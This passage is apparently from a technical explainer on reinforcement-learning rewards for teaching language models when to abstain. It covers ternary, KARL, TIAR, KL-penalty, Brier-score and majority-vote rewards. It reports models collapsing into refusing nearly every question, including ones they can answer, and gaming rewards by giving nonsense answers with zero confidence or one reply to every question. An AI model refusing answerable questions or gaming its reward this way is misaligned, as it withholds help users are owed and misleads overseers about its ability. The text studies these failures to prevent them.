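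Their final results are less extreme than that description. On NaturalQuestions, Llama trained with the ternary reward abstained on 53.6% of questions and Qwen on 83.0%. Gao and colleagues searched over the three batch sizes for their final runs, so they presumably passed over the one where training collapsed. The table below compares the ternary reward with their own method, KARL, and with a binary reward that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The last column is the average score per 100 questions under the ternary reward, where a model that always abstained would score 0.

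| Model | Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 |
| | Binary | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | +12.6 |
| | Ternary | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | +23.4 |
| | KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | +26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | −21.5 |
| | Binary | 37.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% | −26.0 |
| | Ternary | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | +6.8 |
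| | KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% | +2.1 |

For Llama, training on the ternary reward missed a better policy. The policy KARL found scores higher under that same reward, though only by 2.6 points per 100 questions. The collapsed run scored 0, which is 26 points below KARL's policy.

Measured by the ternary reward, the Qwen model that abstained on 83.0% of questions scored better than KARL did. Qwen answered only 37.0% of these questions correctly even when nothing discouraged it from guessing, so it was probably less than 50% likely to be right on most of them, and the ternary reward favors abstaining on such questions. Gao and colleagues rank the methods by a different measure, on which a model that abstains on everything scores 0 and a model that answers everything scores its accuracy. On that measure, KARL beats the ternary reward by 66.8 to 59.8 with Llama and by 51.3 to 26.0 with Qwen.

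A clearer case of a model missing a better policy comes from *To Answer or to Abstain*, which trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search Wikipedia to answer multi-step questions. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and a refusal a fixed bonus. With no bonus, the model reached 49.3% accuracy. With a bonus of 0.05, it refused 99.9% of the questions and got none right. Answering would have earned more on average for any question where the model had more than a 5% chance of success, so it ended up with about 0.05 points per question when it could have earned about 0.49.

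The same bonus design caused no collapse in a model that had already learned to search. When the researchers first fine-tuned Qwen on 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model, a bonus of 0.2 led to 23.9% refusals and 48.8% accuracy, and even a bonus of 0.8 led to only 44.1% refusals. A model that can't yet search well seldom finds a correct answer, so most of its groups of 16 sampled responses presumably contained only errors and refusals. A lone refusal among 15 errors gets an advantage of $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, however small the bonus.

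### Paying for abstention only when every sample fails

KARL changes the reward according to whether the model seems able to answer the question. For each question, training goes through these steps:

1. The model produces eight responses.
2. A program picks out the abstentions by searching for phrases such as "I don't know", and a judge model compares the other responses with the reference answer.
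3. If at least one response is correct, correct answers earn 1, and both errors and abstentions earn −1.
4. If no response is correct, abstentions earn 1 and errors earn −1.

In the group with one correct answer, six errors and one abstention, this lowers the abstention's advantage from +0.90 to −0.38, the same as an error's. But the group with seven errors and one abstention falls under step 4, so its abstention still gets +2.65. The new reward alone therefore doesn't remove the main source of the trap. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama with it from start to finish, the model abstained on 50.0% of NaturalQuestions and got 36.0% right, almost the same as with the ternary reward.

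It would also fail the refuser test from the previous section. If a model abstained on every question, no group would contain a correct answer, so every response would earn the maximum reward of 1. GRPO compares responses within a group, so it still favours answering whenever a correct answer appears. Training can therefore avoid ending in constant abstention, but only if correct answers keep appearing.

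The second part of KARL is a two-stage schedule that addresses this problem. In the first half of training, half of the questions use a binary reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Errors and abstentions both score 0, so a group that contains only errors and abstentions has no effect on the model. The other half of the questions use the four-step reward, which keeps the model abstaining occasionally. In the second half of training, every question uses the four-step reward, which turns many of the remaining errors into abstentions.

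Both stages matter. Without the second, Llama got 50.6% of the questions right but 31.4% wrong. When the first stage used only the binary reward, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce. It got stuck answering every question instead of refusing, and finished with 55.5% right and 44.5% wrong.

*Honesty Is a Race* supports the idea of strengthening correct answers first. In its main experiments, models working on logic puzzles could either make an unproved claim for a fixed reward or attempt a full justification, which earned a reward only if a program accepted it. The unproved claim corresponds to "I don't know". In one set of runs, an attempt initially earned 92% as much as the claim on average. When models were trained with these payoffs from the start, their attempt rate on puzzles where an attempt was the honest response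 fell to a low of between 4% and 15%, and was 47% or less after 160 steps. When the researchers first trained the model only on justifications that passed the check and then switched to the same payoffs, the attempt rate stayed at 67% or above in all three runs.

Those experiments also included a control that rewarded attempts at random, at the model's original success rate. When an attempt was initially worth 95% as much as the claim, all four runs with random rewards collapsed, while four runs with the real checker fell and then recovered to between 68% and 85%. The models recovered because their justifications improved quickly enough. None of these runs divided advantages by the standard deviation, so a model can slide towards the safe response even without the $\sqrt{7}$ effect.

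KARL needs an answer key and enough samples to estimate which questions the model can answer. Llama's accuracy fell from 42.7% to 32.2% with four samples per question instead of eight, because the method more often misclassified questions the model could answer as ones it couldn't. Sixteen samples worked about as well as eight. The training questions also have to include hard ones. Llama hardly learned to abstain when trained on a set where it was already right about 90% of the time, and its answers to the test questions were wrong 51.0% of the time.

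The method also makes the model less cautious than the ternary reward does. If each of eight answers to a question has a 20% chance of being right, there is about an 83% chance that at least one is right, in which case KARL penalises abstaining as much as an error. The ternary reward favours abstaining on such a question. For every 100 questions, Llama gave 7.8 more right answers and 5.2 more wrong ones with KARL than with the ternary reward, which is an improvement unless a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. Qwen gave 14.4 more right answers and 19.1 more wrong ones, which is an improvement only if the ratio of harm to good is below about 0.75. Compared with the binary reward, KARL reduced the share of correct answers by 13.6 percentage points for Llama and 10.7 for Qwen.

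### Adjusting the reward to the question's difficulty

TIAR, the method of Pan and colleagues, also uses the group to judge whether the model can answer, but it measures how often the model succeeds. If a group contains $n_c$ correct answers and $n_w$ wrong ones, the success rate among the attempts is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{n_c}{n_c + n_w}$$

Abstaining avoids an expected loss of $1-\hat{p}$ and gives up an expected gain of $\hat{p}$, so its reward is the difference, $1-2\hat{p}$. This is 1 when every attempt fails, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed. The break-even point remains at 50%, because an attempt earns $2\hat{p}-1$ on average, which equals the reward for abstaining at $\hat{p}=0.5$. The change alters how strongly the reward favours one choice over the other on either side of that point.

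If this reward goes directly into GRPO, a higher reward for abstaining on a hard question raises the group's mean, which reduces the advantage of a rare correct answer. In the group with one correct answer, six errors and one abstention, that advantage drops from 2.33 to 1.90. When Pan and colleagues tried this version, average accuracy was 0.76 percentage points lower than with the ternary reward.

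TIAR therefore calculates every advantage with the ordinary ternary rewards first. It then adds $1-2\hat{p}$ to the advantages of the abstentions and leaves the others alone. The table shows the advantage of an abstention in four groups of eight under each method:

| Group | Ternary | KARL's four-step reward | TIAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 wrong, 1 abstention | +2.65 | +2.65 | +3.65 |
| 1 correct, 6 wrong, 1 abstention | +0.90 | −0.38 | +1.61 |
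| 7 correct, 1 abstention | −2.65 | −2.65 | −3.65 |
| 8 abstentions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

TIAR pushes a model harder towards both answering and abstaining, so it could help the model separate the questions it knows from those it doesn't. But it also pushes harder towards abstaining in the same groups that Gao and colleagues say cause the trap. Once a model abstains eight times out of eight, there are no attempts from which to calculate $\hat{p}$, so TIAR makes no adjustment.

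Pan and colleagues didn't test whether TIAR prevents collapse, because their ternary baseline never collapsed. They trained for 20 steps on 656 CRAG questions and tested the models on AbstentionBench, a collection of datasets that mixes answerable questions with ones a model should decline. Their main measure, abstention F1, combines the share of abstentions that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TIAR had a higher F1 than the ternary reward on 17 of 31 datasets, and average accuracy was nearly the same, at 72.6% against 72.7%. With Qwen3-8B, F1 fell from 85.2 to 79.3 on a dataset of questions with no known answer. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences this small could be chance.

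Like KARL, TIAR needs an answer key and several sampled responses to each question, although GRPO generates the responses anyway. TIAR's estimate of difficulty is rough. If a group contains six abstentions and two attempts, $\hat{p}$ can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

*To Answer or to Abstain* measures the difficulty of each training question before this training begins, using the success rate $p$ of a version of the model that never learned to abstain. The basic reward for refusing is $1 - p^{\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researchers call the "courage" factor. A smaller $\gamma$ makes refusing less attractive. During training, a program compares the share of refusals in each batch with the share that the success rates predict, and lowers the reward for refusing if the model refuses too often.

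That last step counteracts the trap. The reward for refusing approaches −1 as refusals approach 100% of the batch. By the time refusals are halfway between the predicted share and 100%, a refusal earns less than a wrong answer on every question. If the method predicts 40% refusals, this happens by 70%. Groups of errors and refusals, which usually train the model to refuse, then train it to try answering.

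This method worked in the setting where a fixed bonus of 0.05 had produced 99.9% refusals. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the model refused 24.6% of questions and got 45.9% right, 3.4 percentage points fewer than with no reward for refusing. Of the answers it gave, 59.1% were right, up from 50.0%. For the model that had already learned to search, the share of all questions it got right fell from 55.2% to 52.9%, while the share of its answers that were right rose from 55.9% to 66.2%. The researchers had to find a good value of $\gamma$ by trial and error, and at $\gamma = 1$ the model without prior search training got only 32.2% of the questions right.

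## Why a KL penalty does not prevent the collapse, and training a confidence report instead

A KL penalty can fail to prevent the collapse, so it does not replace the methods in the previous section, which all change the reward for a refusal. Che and colleagues explain that as the model stops answering, the penalty's pull back towards the starting model fades along with the reward's push towards refusing, so the model keeps refusing.

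In most of their examples, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses $\lambda = 4.5$, so the threshold for answering is 82%.

### One factor in both forces

Suppose the model first chooses whether to answer and then writes the answer. Its chance of answering is

$$\sigma(v) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-v}}$$

where $v$ is a number that training can raise or lower. At $v = 0$ the model answers half the time, and at large negative values it almost always refuses. If answering a question earns $m = (1+\lambda)q - \lambda$ points on average, the expected reward is $\sigma(v)\,m$, since refusing earns nothing. Training follows the slope of that reward:

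$$\frac{d}{dv}\,\sigma(v)\,m = \sigma'(v)\,m, \qquad \sigma'(v) = \sigma(v)\,(1-\sigma(v))$$

The KL penalty compares the current chance of answering with the starting model's chance, $\sigma(v_0)$. For a choice between two options, the slope of the KL divergence with respect to the probability is the difference in log-odds, $v - v_0$. The chain rule then brings in the same factor as before:

$$\frac{d}{dv}\,\mathrm{KL} = \sigma'(v)\,(v - v_0)$$

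So the combined gradient with respect to $v$ is $\sigma'(v)\,[\,m - \beta(v - v_0)\,]$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The reward and penalty terms both shrink towards zero as the model stops answering.

The ten-question example shows how large the two forces are. At $\lambda = 4.5$, answering earns 0.45 points on each easy question and loses 3.4 on each hard one, for an average of −1.86. Suppose all ten questions share one value of $v$ and the starting model answers 88% of the time, as it does in Che and colleagues' simulations. Suppose also that $\beta$ is 0.01, within the range they consider typical.

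| Chance of answering | $\sigma'(v)$ | Reward's push towards refusing | KL penalty's pull towards answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.465 | 0.0050 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0184 | 0.00065 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.000186 | 0.000011 |

The pull grows from about 1% of the push to 6%, because $v$ is further from its starting value $v_0$. The two balance only when $v$ is 186 below $v_0$, where the model answers about once in $10^{80}$ attempts.

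Comparing total scores leads to the same conclusion. As the model moves toward refusing everything, the KL divergence is highest at full refusal, where it is $\log(1/0.12)$, or about 2.12 per question. Multiplied by $\beta$, this gives a penalty of 0.02 points, while refusing everything raises the starting model's score by an average of 1.64 points. The penalty would have to be 77 times stronger before the starting model scored as well as one that refuses everything.

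### The three conditions

Che and colleagues' proof requires three things to be true at once:

- Answering every question loses points on average.
- The questions share parameters, through a readout with a limited range.
- Refusing is a separate action that the model can choose during training.

If any of them is missing, the collapse disappears in the models they analyse.

When the questions share a general tendency to answer, the hard ones lower it for all of them. If each question had its own $v$ instead, each $v$ would settle at $v_0 + m/\beta$. In the example, this is about 47 for an easy question and −338 for a hard one, so the model would answer the easy questions and refuse the rest. Che and colleagues simulated a model of this kind, and it answered 25.9% of the questions, the same share as the best possible policy.

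A model with shared parameters can still learn to tell the two kinds of question apart, but the learning signal for this is also multiplied by $\sigma'(v)$, so it weakens as the model refuses more. In Che and colleagues' theoretical model, the decision to answer depends on a confidence signal limited to values between 0 and 1. The weight on that signal must become large to outweigh the general tendency to refuse, but it grows only with the logarithm of training time. After 10 million units of time in one simulation with a weak signal, the model's preferred action was still to refuse every question. Without the limit on the signal, a simulated model recovered by about 10,000 units.

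### A reward curve that keeps improving

As in the first section's example, the average reward rises while coverage falls, and the formulas show how fast. When the chance of answering, $p$, is small, $\sigma'(v)$ is roughly $p$. In the example, the reward therefore lowers $v$ at a rate of $1.86p$. A change in $v$ changes $p$ in proportion to $p$ itself, so

$$\frac{dp}{dt} \approx -1.86\,p^2, \qquad p \approx \frac{1}{1.86\,t}, \qquad \text{average reward} \approx -1.86\,p \approx -\frac{1}{t}$$

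Here $t$ is training time, the number of steps multiplied by the step size. The average reward is about −0.01 at $t = 100$ and −0.001 at $t = 1{,}000$, while coverage falls from about 0.5% to 0.05%. The figure 1.86 cancels out of the reward, so a harsher penalty gives nearly the same curve.

Che and colleagues prove a version of this law for their shared readout, with a lower bound that falls slightly faster than $1/t$. The strength of the KL penalty makes little difference. In their simulations, the average reward eventually rose above zero because the few questions the model still answered were mostly worth answering. This happened at about $t = 11{,}800$ with $\beta = 0.0001$ and $t = 8{,}700$ with $\beta = 0.01$, so a penalty 100 times stronger shortened the time to recovery by only about a quarter.

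Refusing earns 0 under this rule, so a negative average reward that rises toward 0 is a warning sign. Plotting coverage on the same chart, with a separate line for questions the starting model got right, would reveal the collapse immediately.

### KL in the opposite direction

Because the usual penalty is an average over the current model's responses, it says little about responses the current model has stopped giving. The opposite version averages $\log(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta)$ over the starting model's responses, and becomes infinite if the current model never gives a response that the starting model sometimes gave. (Papers disagree about which of the two to call "reverse KL".) Its slope is

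$$\frac{d}{dv}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) = \sigma(v) - \sigma(v_0)$$

In the example, this approaches −0.88 as the model stops answering, while the usual version approaches 0. The penalty's pull stays at full strength as the reward's push fades, and the two balance when the model answers about 0.5% of the time. The model is still nearly silent, but about 4% of its groups of eight would contain an answer for training to reinforce.

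Che and colleagues write that training from human feedback uses the direction that permits collapse. That is true of the objective as researchers write it, including the GRPO formula in the first section, but the code often does something else. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, examined a popular way of estimating the penalty from samples:

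$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)} - 1$$

This estimator has the right average value. But when a program differentiates it directly, the resulting gradient leaves out how changing the model changes which responses it samples. For a single choice, such as whether to answer, this gives, on average, the gradient of the KL in the opposite direction. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that nearly every GRPO implementation uses the estimator this way.

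Ordinary GRPO code may therefore resist the collapse better than the theory predicts, but relying on this would be unwise. The KL penalty's pull back toward answering comes almost entirely from samples in which the model answers. If the model answers once in 10,000 attempts, that sample has a weight of about 8,800 and the others have almost none, so most batches produce almost no pull. Training code that limits large gradients would also shrink the rare large gradient from that sample.

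Correcting the code would remove even this protection. *What Broke & Why* recommends moving the penalty into the reward, which gives the intended gradient, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes an option in the training library verl that does this. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) supports the correction, having found that biased gradients could destabilise training and that unbiased ones produced better models. A developer who wants the KL in the opposite direction can choose it deliberately, as *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) did to keep a model's solutions varied. Che and colleagues' language-model runs used the standard direction with an unbiased gradient, so they don't show how much the opposite direction would help.

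### How group normalisation erases the penalty

GRPO's division by the standard deviation causes a separate problem once answers become rare. A lone answer among seven refusals gets an advantage of $+\sqrt{7}$ if it is correct and $-\sqrt{7}$ if it is wrong, because the size of the reward cancels, as it did for a lone abstention in the previous section. A penalty of 9 has the same effect as a penalty of 1. The average push on a question is then proportional to

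$$q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$$

which changes sign at 50%, whatever threshold the designer intended. Che and colleagues show that this happens when the model answers less often than about once per group.

With $\lambda = 4.5$, the designer wants the model to refuse when its chance of being right is below 82%. But between 50% and 82%, GRPO pushes the model towards refusing when answers are common and towards answering when they are rare. If each question had its own $v$, the model would end up answering questions in this range roughly once per group. The group size would then determine how often it answers them, and a harsher penalty wouldn't help. A reward that uses a penalty of 1, as TruthRL's does, is unaffected.

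This doesn't prevent the collapse if hard questions still outweigh easy ones. In the ten-question example, $2q-1$ averages −0.04, so training still pushes the model towards refusing, though much more weakly.

Another common technique, dynamic sampling, discards groups in which every response earned the same reward and generates new ones. Each update then contains a useful signal but requires more responses. At an answer rate of 0.1%, a program has to generate about 125 groups of eight to find one that isn't all refusals. Che and colleagues prove that the expected push from the reward, per response generated, is the same as without the filter. The KL penalty acts once per update, so it becomes weaker per response generated.

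They checked several of these predictions with recorded answers from a real language model, training only a small component that decided whether to answer. Increasing the group size from 64 to 256 lowered the answer rate at which GRPO's behaviour changed by a factor of 3.79, close to the predicted 4. Below that rate, changing the penalty made no measurable difference.

### Silencing questions the model can still answer

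In the main experiments, Che and colleagues trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. They chose a training mix that met their first condition. The model was right about 15–35% of the time on 80% of the questions, and at least 90% of the time on the other 20%. The first token of each response had to be one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so they could read the exact probability of answering from the model. A refusal ended the response. They didn't divide advantages by the standard deviation, so that step can't explain the results.

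They then tested the model on 500 separate questions of the easier kind. In all three runs, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000.

To test whether the model could still answer, they fixed its first token to the answer symbol, sampled 256 answers to each question and graded them. On average, 94–97% were correct throughout training. Depending on the run, 432 to 461 of the 500 questions also passed a stricter test at every checkpoint, which required enough correct answers (roughly 220 of the 256) to make it statistically likely that the model's true accuracy on the question exceeded the 82% threshold. The model refused these questions even though answering them would have earned points on average.

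Forced answering is useful beyond this experiment because a low answer rate alone doesn't show whether a model can't answer correctly or has learned to refuse. Anyone who controls the start of the response can try it. The result is harder to interpret when refusals take many forms, since a model can begin an answer and then refuse partway through.

A control experiment tested whether the hard questions caused the collapse. It used the same questions and random numbers and kept the KL penalty, but ignored the rewards from the hard questions. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000 at every check in all three runs. This is strong evidence that the rewards from the hard questions lowered the probability of answering the easy ones. It is weaker evidence about the KL penalty, because the control didn't change the penalty's direction or strength. To study the penalty,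 Che and colleagues measured the gradients directly on a fixed batch at the end of training. In the collapsed models, the gradient from the reward was zero and the gradient from the KL penalty on answering was below $2 \times 10^{-10}$. In the control, the reward gradient was 108.

They ran the larger Qwen2.5-7B only once. It refused more often at the start, answering about half of the questions it could answer when it had the option to refuse. Its median probability of answering also collapsed within ten steps and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. The median recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943 and ended at 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65, so the model was still refusing many questions it could answer. The theory predicts such a late recovery, but a developer who stopped at step 5,000 would have seen no sign of it.

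These experiments show that the collapse can happen in a real language model, but not how often it happens in ordinary training. Che and colleagues chose the question mix so that the model would lose points, and they tested only one family of models. They also gave the model a single token for refusing, so they didn't test refusals written in free text. Their proof doesn't cover networks whose answers and refusals share all their parameters. Ordinary language models work this way, so the evidence for them is experimental.

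This is also not Goodhart's law in the strict sense, which applies when the score is a proxy for the real goal, for example when a fallible judge decides which answers are correct. Che and colleagues assume that the score is the real goal, with a correct answer worth 1 point to the user and a wrong one worth −4.5. The highest-scoring policy answers the easy questions, as the user would want, but training fails to find it. That is the second of the two faults described in the first section.

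### Answer every question and report a confidence

Che and colleagues' fix removes the option to refuse during training. The model has to answer every question and give a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. After training, the developer sets a threshold, and the user sees a refusal whenever $c$ falls below it.

To make the confidence honest, they use the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging probability forecasts. If $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model earns

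$$1 - (Y - c)^2$$

A confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99 if the answer is right and 0.19 if it is wrong. For an answer with probability $q$ of being right, the average is

$$q\,[1-(1-c)^2] + (1-q)\,[1-c^2] = 1 - q + 2qc - c^2$$

The slope of the average score with respect to $c$ is $2(q-c)$, so the average is highest when $c = q$. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Training also doesn't stall when the reported confidence is far too low. If the model reports zero confidence in an answer that is right 90% of the time, the slope is 1.8, and no factor shrinks it towards zero.

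But the Brier score can't be the whole reward. When the model reports its confidence honestly, its average score is $1 - q + q^2$, which is lowest at $q = 0.5$. When $q$ is below 0.5, the model can raise its score by making its answers worse. It can get a perfect score by answering nonsense and reporting a confidence of 0.

Che and colleagues therefore add $\alpha$ points for a correct answer:

| Chance of being right | Brier score alone | With $\alpha = 1$ | With $\alpha = 2$ |
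|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 1.04 | 1.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 1.81 | 2.71 |

With $\alpha = 1$, a better answer always scores more, but the incentive to improve almost disappears when the chance of being right is near zero. Raising that chance from 0 to 1% adds only 0.0001 points, compared with 0.0101 when $\alpha = 2$. They therefore recommend a value above 1 and use 2.

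This reward is closely related to Kalai and colleagues' test, with its penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for a stated threshold $t$. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove that averaging that test over many thresholds produces a reward for stated confidence that encourages both honesty and effort. Suppose the model takes the test at every $t$, answering where $t$ is below $c$ and refusing where it is above. If threshold $t$ has weight $2(1-t)$, a correct answer earns

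$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2$$

and a wrong one earns

$$-\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -c^2$$

Apart from a constant, this is the $\alpha = 1$ reward. The confidence report therefore works for every penalty, so the developer can choose the penalty after training.

A proper scoring rule can still fail in training if the score is constant over part of its range. Che and colleagues tried making the Brier score constant whenever the confidence was below the deployment threshold. Honest reports were still among the best choices, but the constant score provided no gradient in that region. In one simulation with a threshold of 0.750, the confidence stopped at 0.7499.

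### How well the confidence report works

On the same kind of question mix, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B this way three times. At the 82% threshold, coverage rose from 47% to 78–81%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. Runs with a different optimiser and fewer steps reached only about 60% coverage. One run with the 7B model ended at 98% coverage and 94% accuracy.

In these runs, a small linear component calculated the confidence from the model's internal state after the model had read the question, rather than the model writing it out. Che and colleagues blame that component for the smaller model's low starting coverage, because it gave below-threshold confidence to many questions that the model answered correctly more than 90% of the time.

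In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had already used the $\alpha = 1$ reward to train a model to write its confidence in words and numbers. The model reasons about a question, answers it, discusses what might be wrong and then states a probability. They trained Qwen2.5-7B without a KL penalty on HotpotQA questions, after removing some of the passages needed to answer them, and compared several rewards on that dataset. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, where 0 is perfect.

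| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 |
| Brier score only | 0% | 0.00 |
| Brier score only, without training the answer itself | 62.0% | 0.08 |
| Correctness plus 0.5 for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.31 |

Adding the Brier score almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. But when the model that had learned to answer 63% of the questions was trained on the Brier score alone, it quickly switched to empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. This is effectively universal refusal. Goodhart's law does apply here, because the model reached the target of perfect calibration by giving answers that were certain to be wrong.

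Damani and colleagues told the model in the last row never to abstain during testing so that they could measure its confidence. The 62.1% result therefore shows that the model could still answer, but not how often it would have refused if allowed.

Another proper scoring rule, the logarithmic score, is riskier because its penalties have no upper limit. Damani and colleagues tested it on an artificial task in which the model saw up to five random draws and had to predict the next one from five options. The model could also give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. When trained with the correctness reward plus the logarithmic score, it gave the invalid answer almost every time. With the Brier score instead, it predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the logarithmic score didn't collapse and reached 59.5% accuracy, so a reward that is higher for worthless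 answers on hard questions doesn't always produce them.

Tan and colleagues tested how much weight the reward must give correctness. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B on the Brier score alone, accuracy fell close to zero on all four datasets. They also tried giving correctness half the weight of the Brier score. An honest answer then gets an average reward of $q(2q-1)$, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0. The honest answer gets more only when its chance of being correct, $q$, is above 50%, so the model again has an incentive to refuse harder questions, even though the reward has no term for refusal.

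| Test questions | Correctness only | Correctness at half the Brier weight | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA with passages removed, easy | 62.7% | 53.0% | 63.2% |
| HotpotQA with passages removed, medium | 42.5% | 23.2% | 41.8% |
| HotpotQA with passages removed, hard | 21.0% | 9.6% | 20.3% |
| DeepMath, easy | 53.1% | 0.0% | 51.1% |
| BigMath, hard | 32.3% | 31.9% | 31.2% |

On HotpotQA, the half-weight reward cut accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. On DeepMath, it wiped out accuracy at every difficulty level. By the end of such runs, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Accuracy on BigMath barely changed, even on hard questions where answering should have lost points. Tan and colleagues leave open why accuracy does not collapse on some datasets.

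Equal weights avoided collapse in all of these tests and in Damani and colleagues' experiments. Che and colleagues' argument for a weight above 1 is sound in theory, particularly for questions the model almost never gets right, but no direct comparison shows that the extra weight is necessary.

The stated confidence is more reliable on some questions than on others. On six datasets unlike the training data, Damani and colleagues' model had an average calibration error of 0.21. That is much lower than the 0.46 from correctness training alone, but still large enough to put many questions on the wrong side of a refusal threshold. The team used the confidences to weight votes among several answers and didn't test a system that refuses when confidence is below a fixed level. Che and colleagues did use such a threshold, but not with confidence that the model wrote itself.

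Grading errors also carry over into the confidence report. Che and colleagues limit their claims to grading by a program, because a language-model judge may give credit to hedged answers. If a judge replaces the answer key, the model learns to predict the judge's verdict. It will then report low confidence in a true answer that the judge tends to reject, and the model will refuse to give it because its confidence is below the threshold.

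## Majority-vote rewards, where refusals can win the vote

A developer with no answer key and no judge can still get an agreement signal by comparing a model's responses with each other. The best-known method of this kind is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *TTRL* (2025). It trains a model on the questions of the test itself, without using their answers. For each question:

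1. The model writes 64 responses.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response and finds the most common one.
3. A response earns 1 if its answer matches the most common one and 0 if it doesn't.
4. GRPO updates the model using 32 of the responses.

This works well on competition mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, and its average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%.

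Most of the rewards can be right even when the vote is wrong. Early in the AIME training, the most common answer was correct on only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards matched those an answer key would have given. The model's wrong answers were scattered, and its most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of its predictions. When the majority label was wrong, most wrong responses therefore still differed from it and correctly earned 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". It depends on wrong answers differing from one another, whereas stock refusals are nearly identical.

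### How a 40% minority wins

Suppose a model refuses a question 40% of the time, always in the same words, and gives each of six different answers, one of them right, 10% of the time. The model tries to answer 60% of the time, but the refusal is four times as common as any single answer. If the program counts the refusal as an answer, the refusal wins about 71% of votes among 8 samples, with ties broken at random, and more than 99% of votes among 64.

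When refusal wins the vote, every refusal earns 1 and every attempt earns 0. Half of these rewards are wrong by an answer key that gives refusals 0, because the refusals should have earned 0 and the right answer 1. If one of the wrong answers had won instead, only 20% of the rewards would be wrong.

When refusal is the model's most probable answer, collecting more votes makes it more certain to win. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that, for questions with two possible answers, the chance that the majority answer differs from the model's most probable answer shrinks exponentially as the number of votes grows. If the most probable answer is wrong, the label therefore becomes almost certain to be wrong, and they note that this error is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision.

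The pressure is easiest to calculate with a smoother reward, equal to the chance that another sample from the model agrees. A refusal earns 0.4 and each answer earns 0.1, so the average reward is

$$0.4^2 + 6 \times 0.1^2 = 0.22$$

The refusal has an advantage of +0.18 and each answer has an advantage of −0.12, so training makes the right answer less likely at the same rate as the five wrong ones.

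The first section mentioned a proposition that majority-vote training drives the probability of the initial favourite to 1, whether or not it is right. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove a version that shows how fast this can happen. Let $p$ be the favourite's current probability, and suppose an update finds the best trade-off between the vote reward and a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ for moving away from the current model. The new probability $p'$ then satisfies

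$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $\beta = 1$, three such updates would take the refusal from 40% to 64%, then 83%, then 93%, though a real update moves the model only part of the way. The proof assumes that the favourite stays the same and that each update makes it more likely. In the limit, the model gives only responses that end in the favourite, in the same relative proportions as before training.

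A KL penalty toward the original model would eventually stop this growth, with the refusal's odds leveling off at $e^{1/\beta}$ times their starting value. At the usual penalty strength, that limit is too high to make a practical difference. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used $\beta = 0.001$ in a similar method, which puts the limit at $e^{1000}$ times the starting odds.

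### One reply to every question

The formulas above treat each question separately, so under them a model would refuse only where refusal was already its most likely response. Training can also push a model towards giving the same reply to every question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this is an optimal policy under the vote reward, because the samples then always agree.

A model that refuses every question in the same words would therefore earn the maximum reward of 1 each time, as would a model that always answers correctly, so the reward doesn't favor either behavior. Which one the model learns depends on its starting point and on which is easier to learn.

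In some runs, the model has ended up giving the same reply to every question, though that reply was a number or a template, not a refusal. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 maths problems. For the first 400 to 600 steps, its accuracy on other tests rose about as fast as in training with an answer key. Later, its accuracy collapsed as the vote reward jumped. The collapsed model wrote almost random text followed by a final answer that hardly depended on the question.

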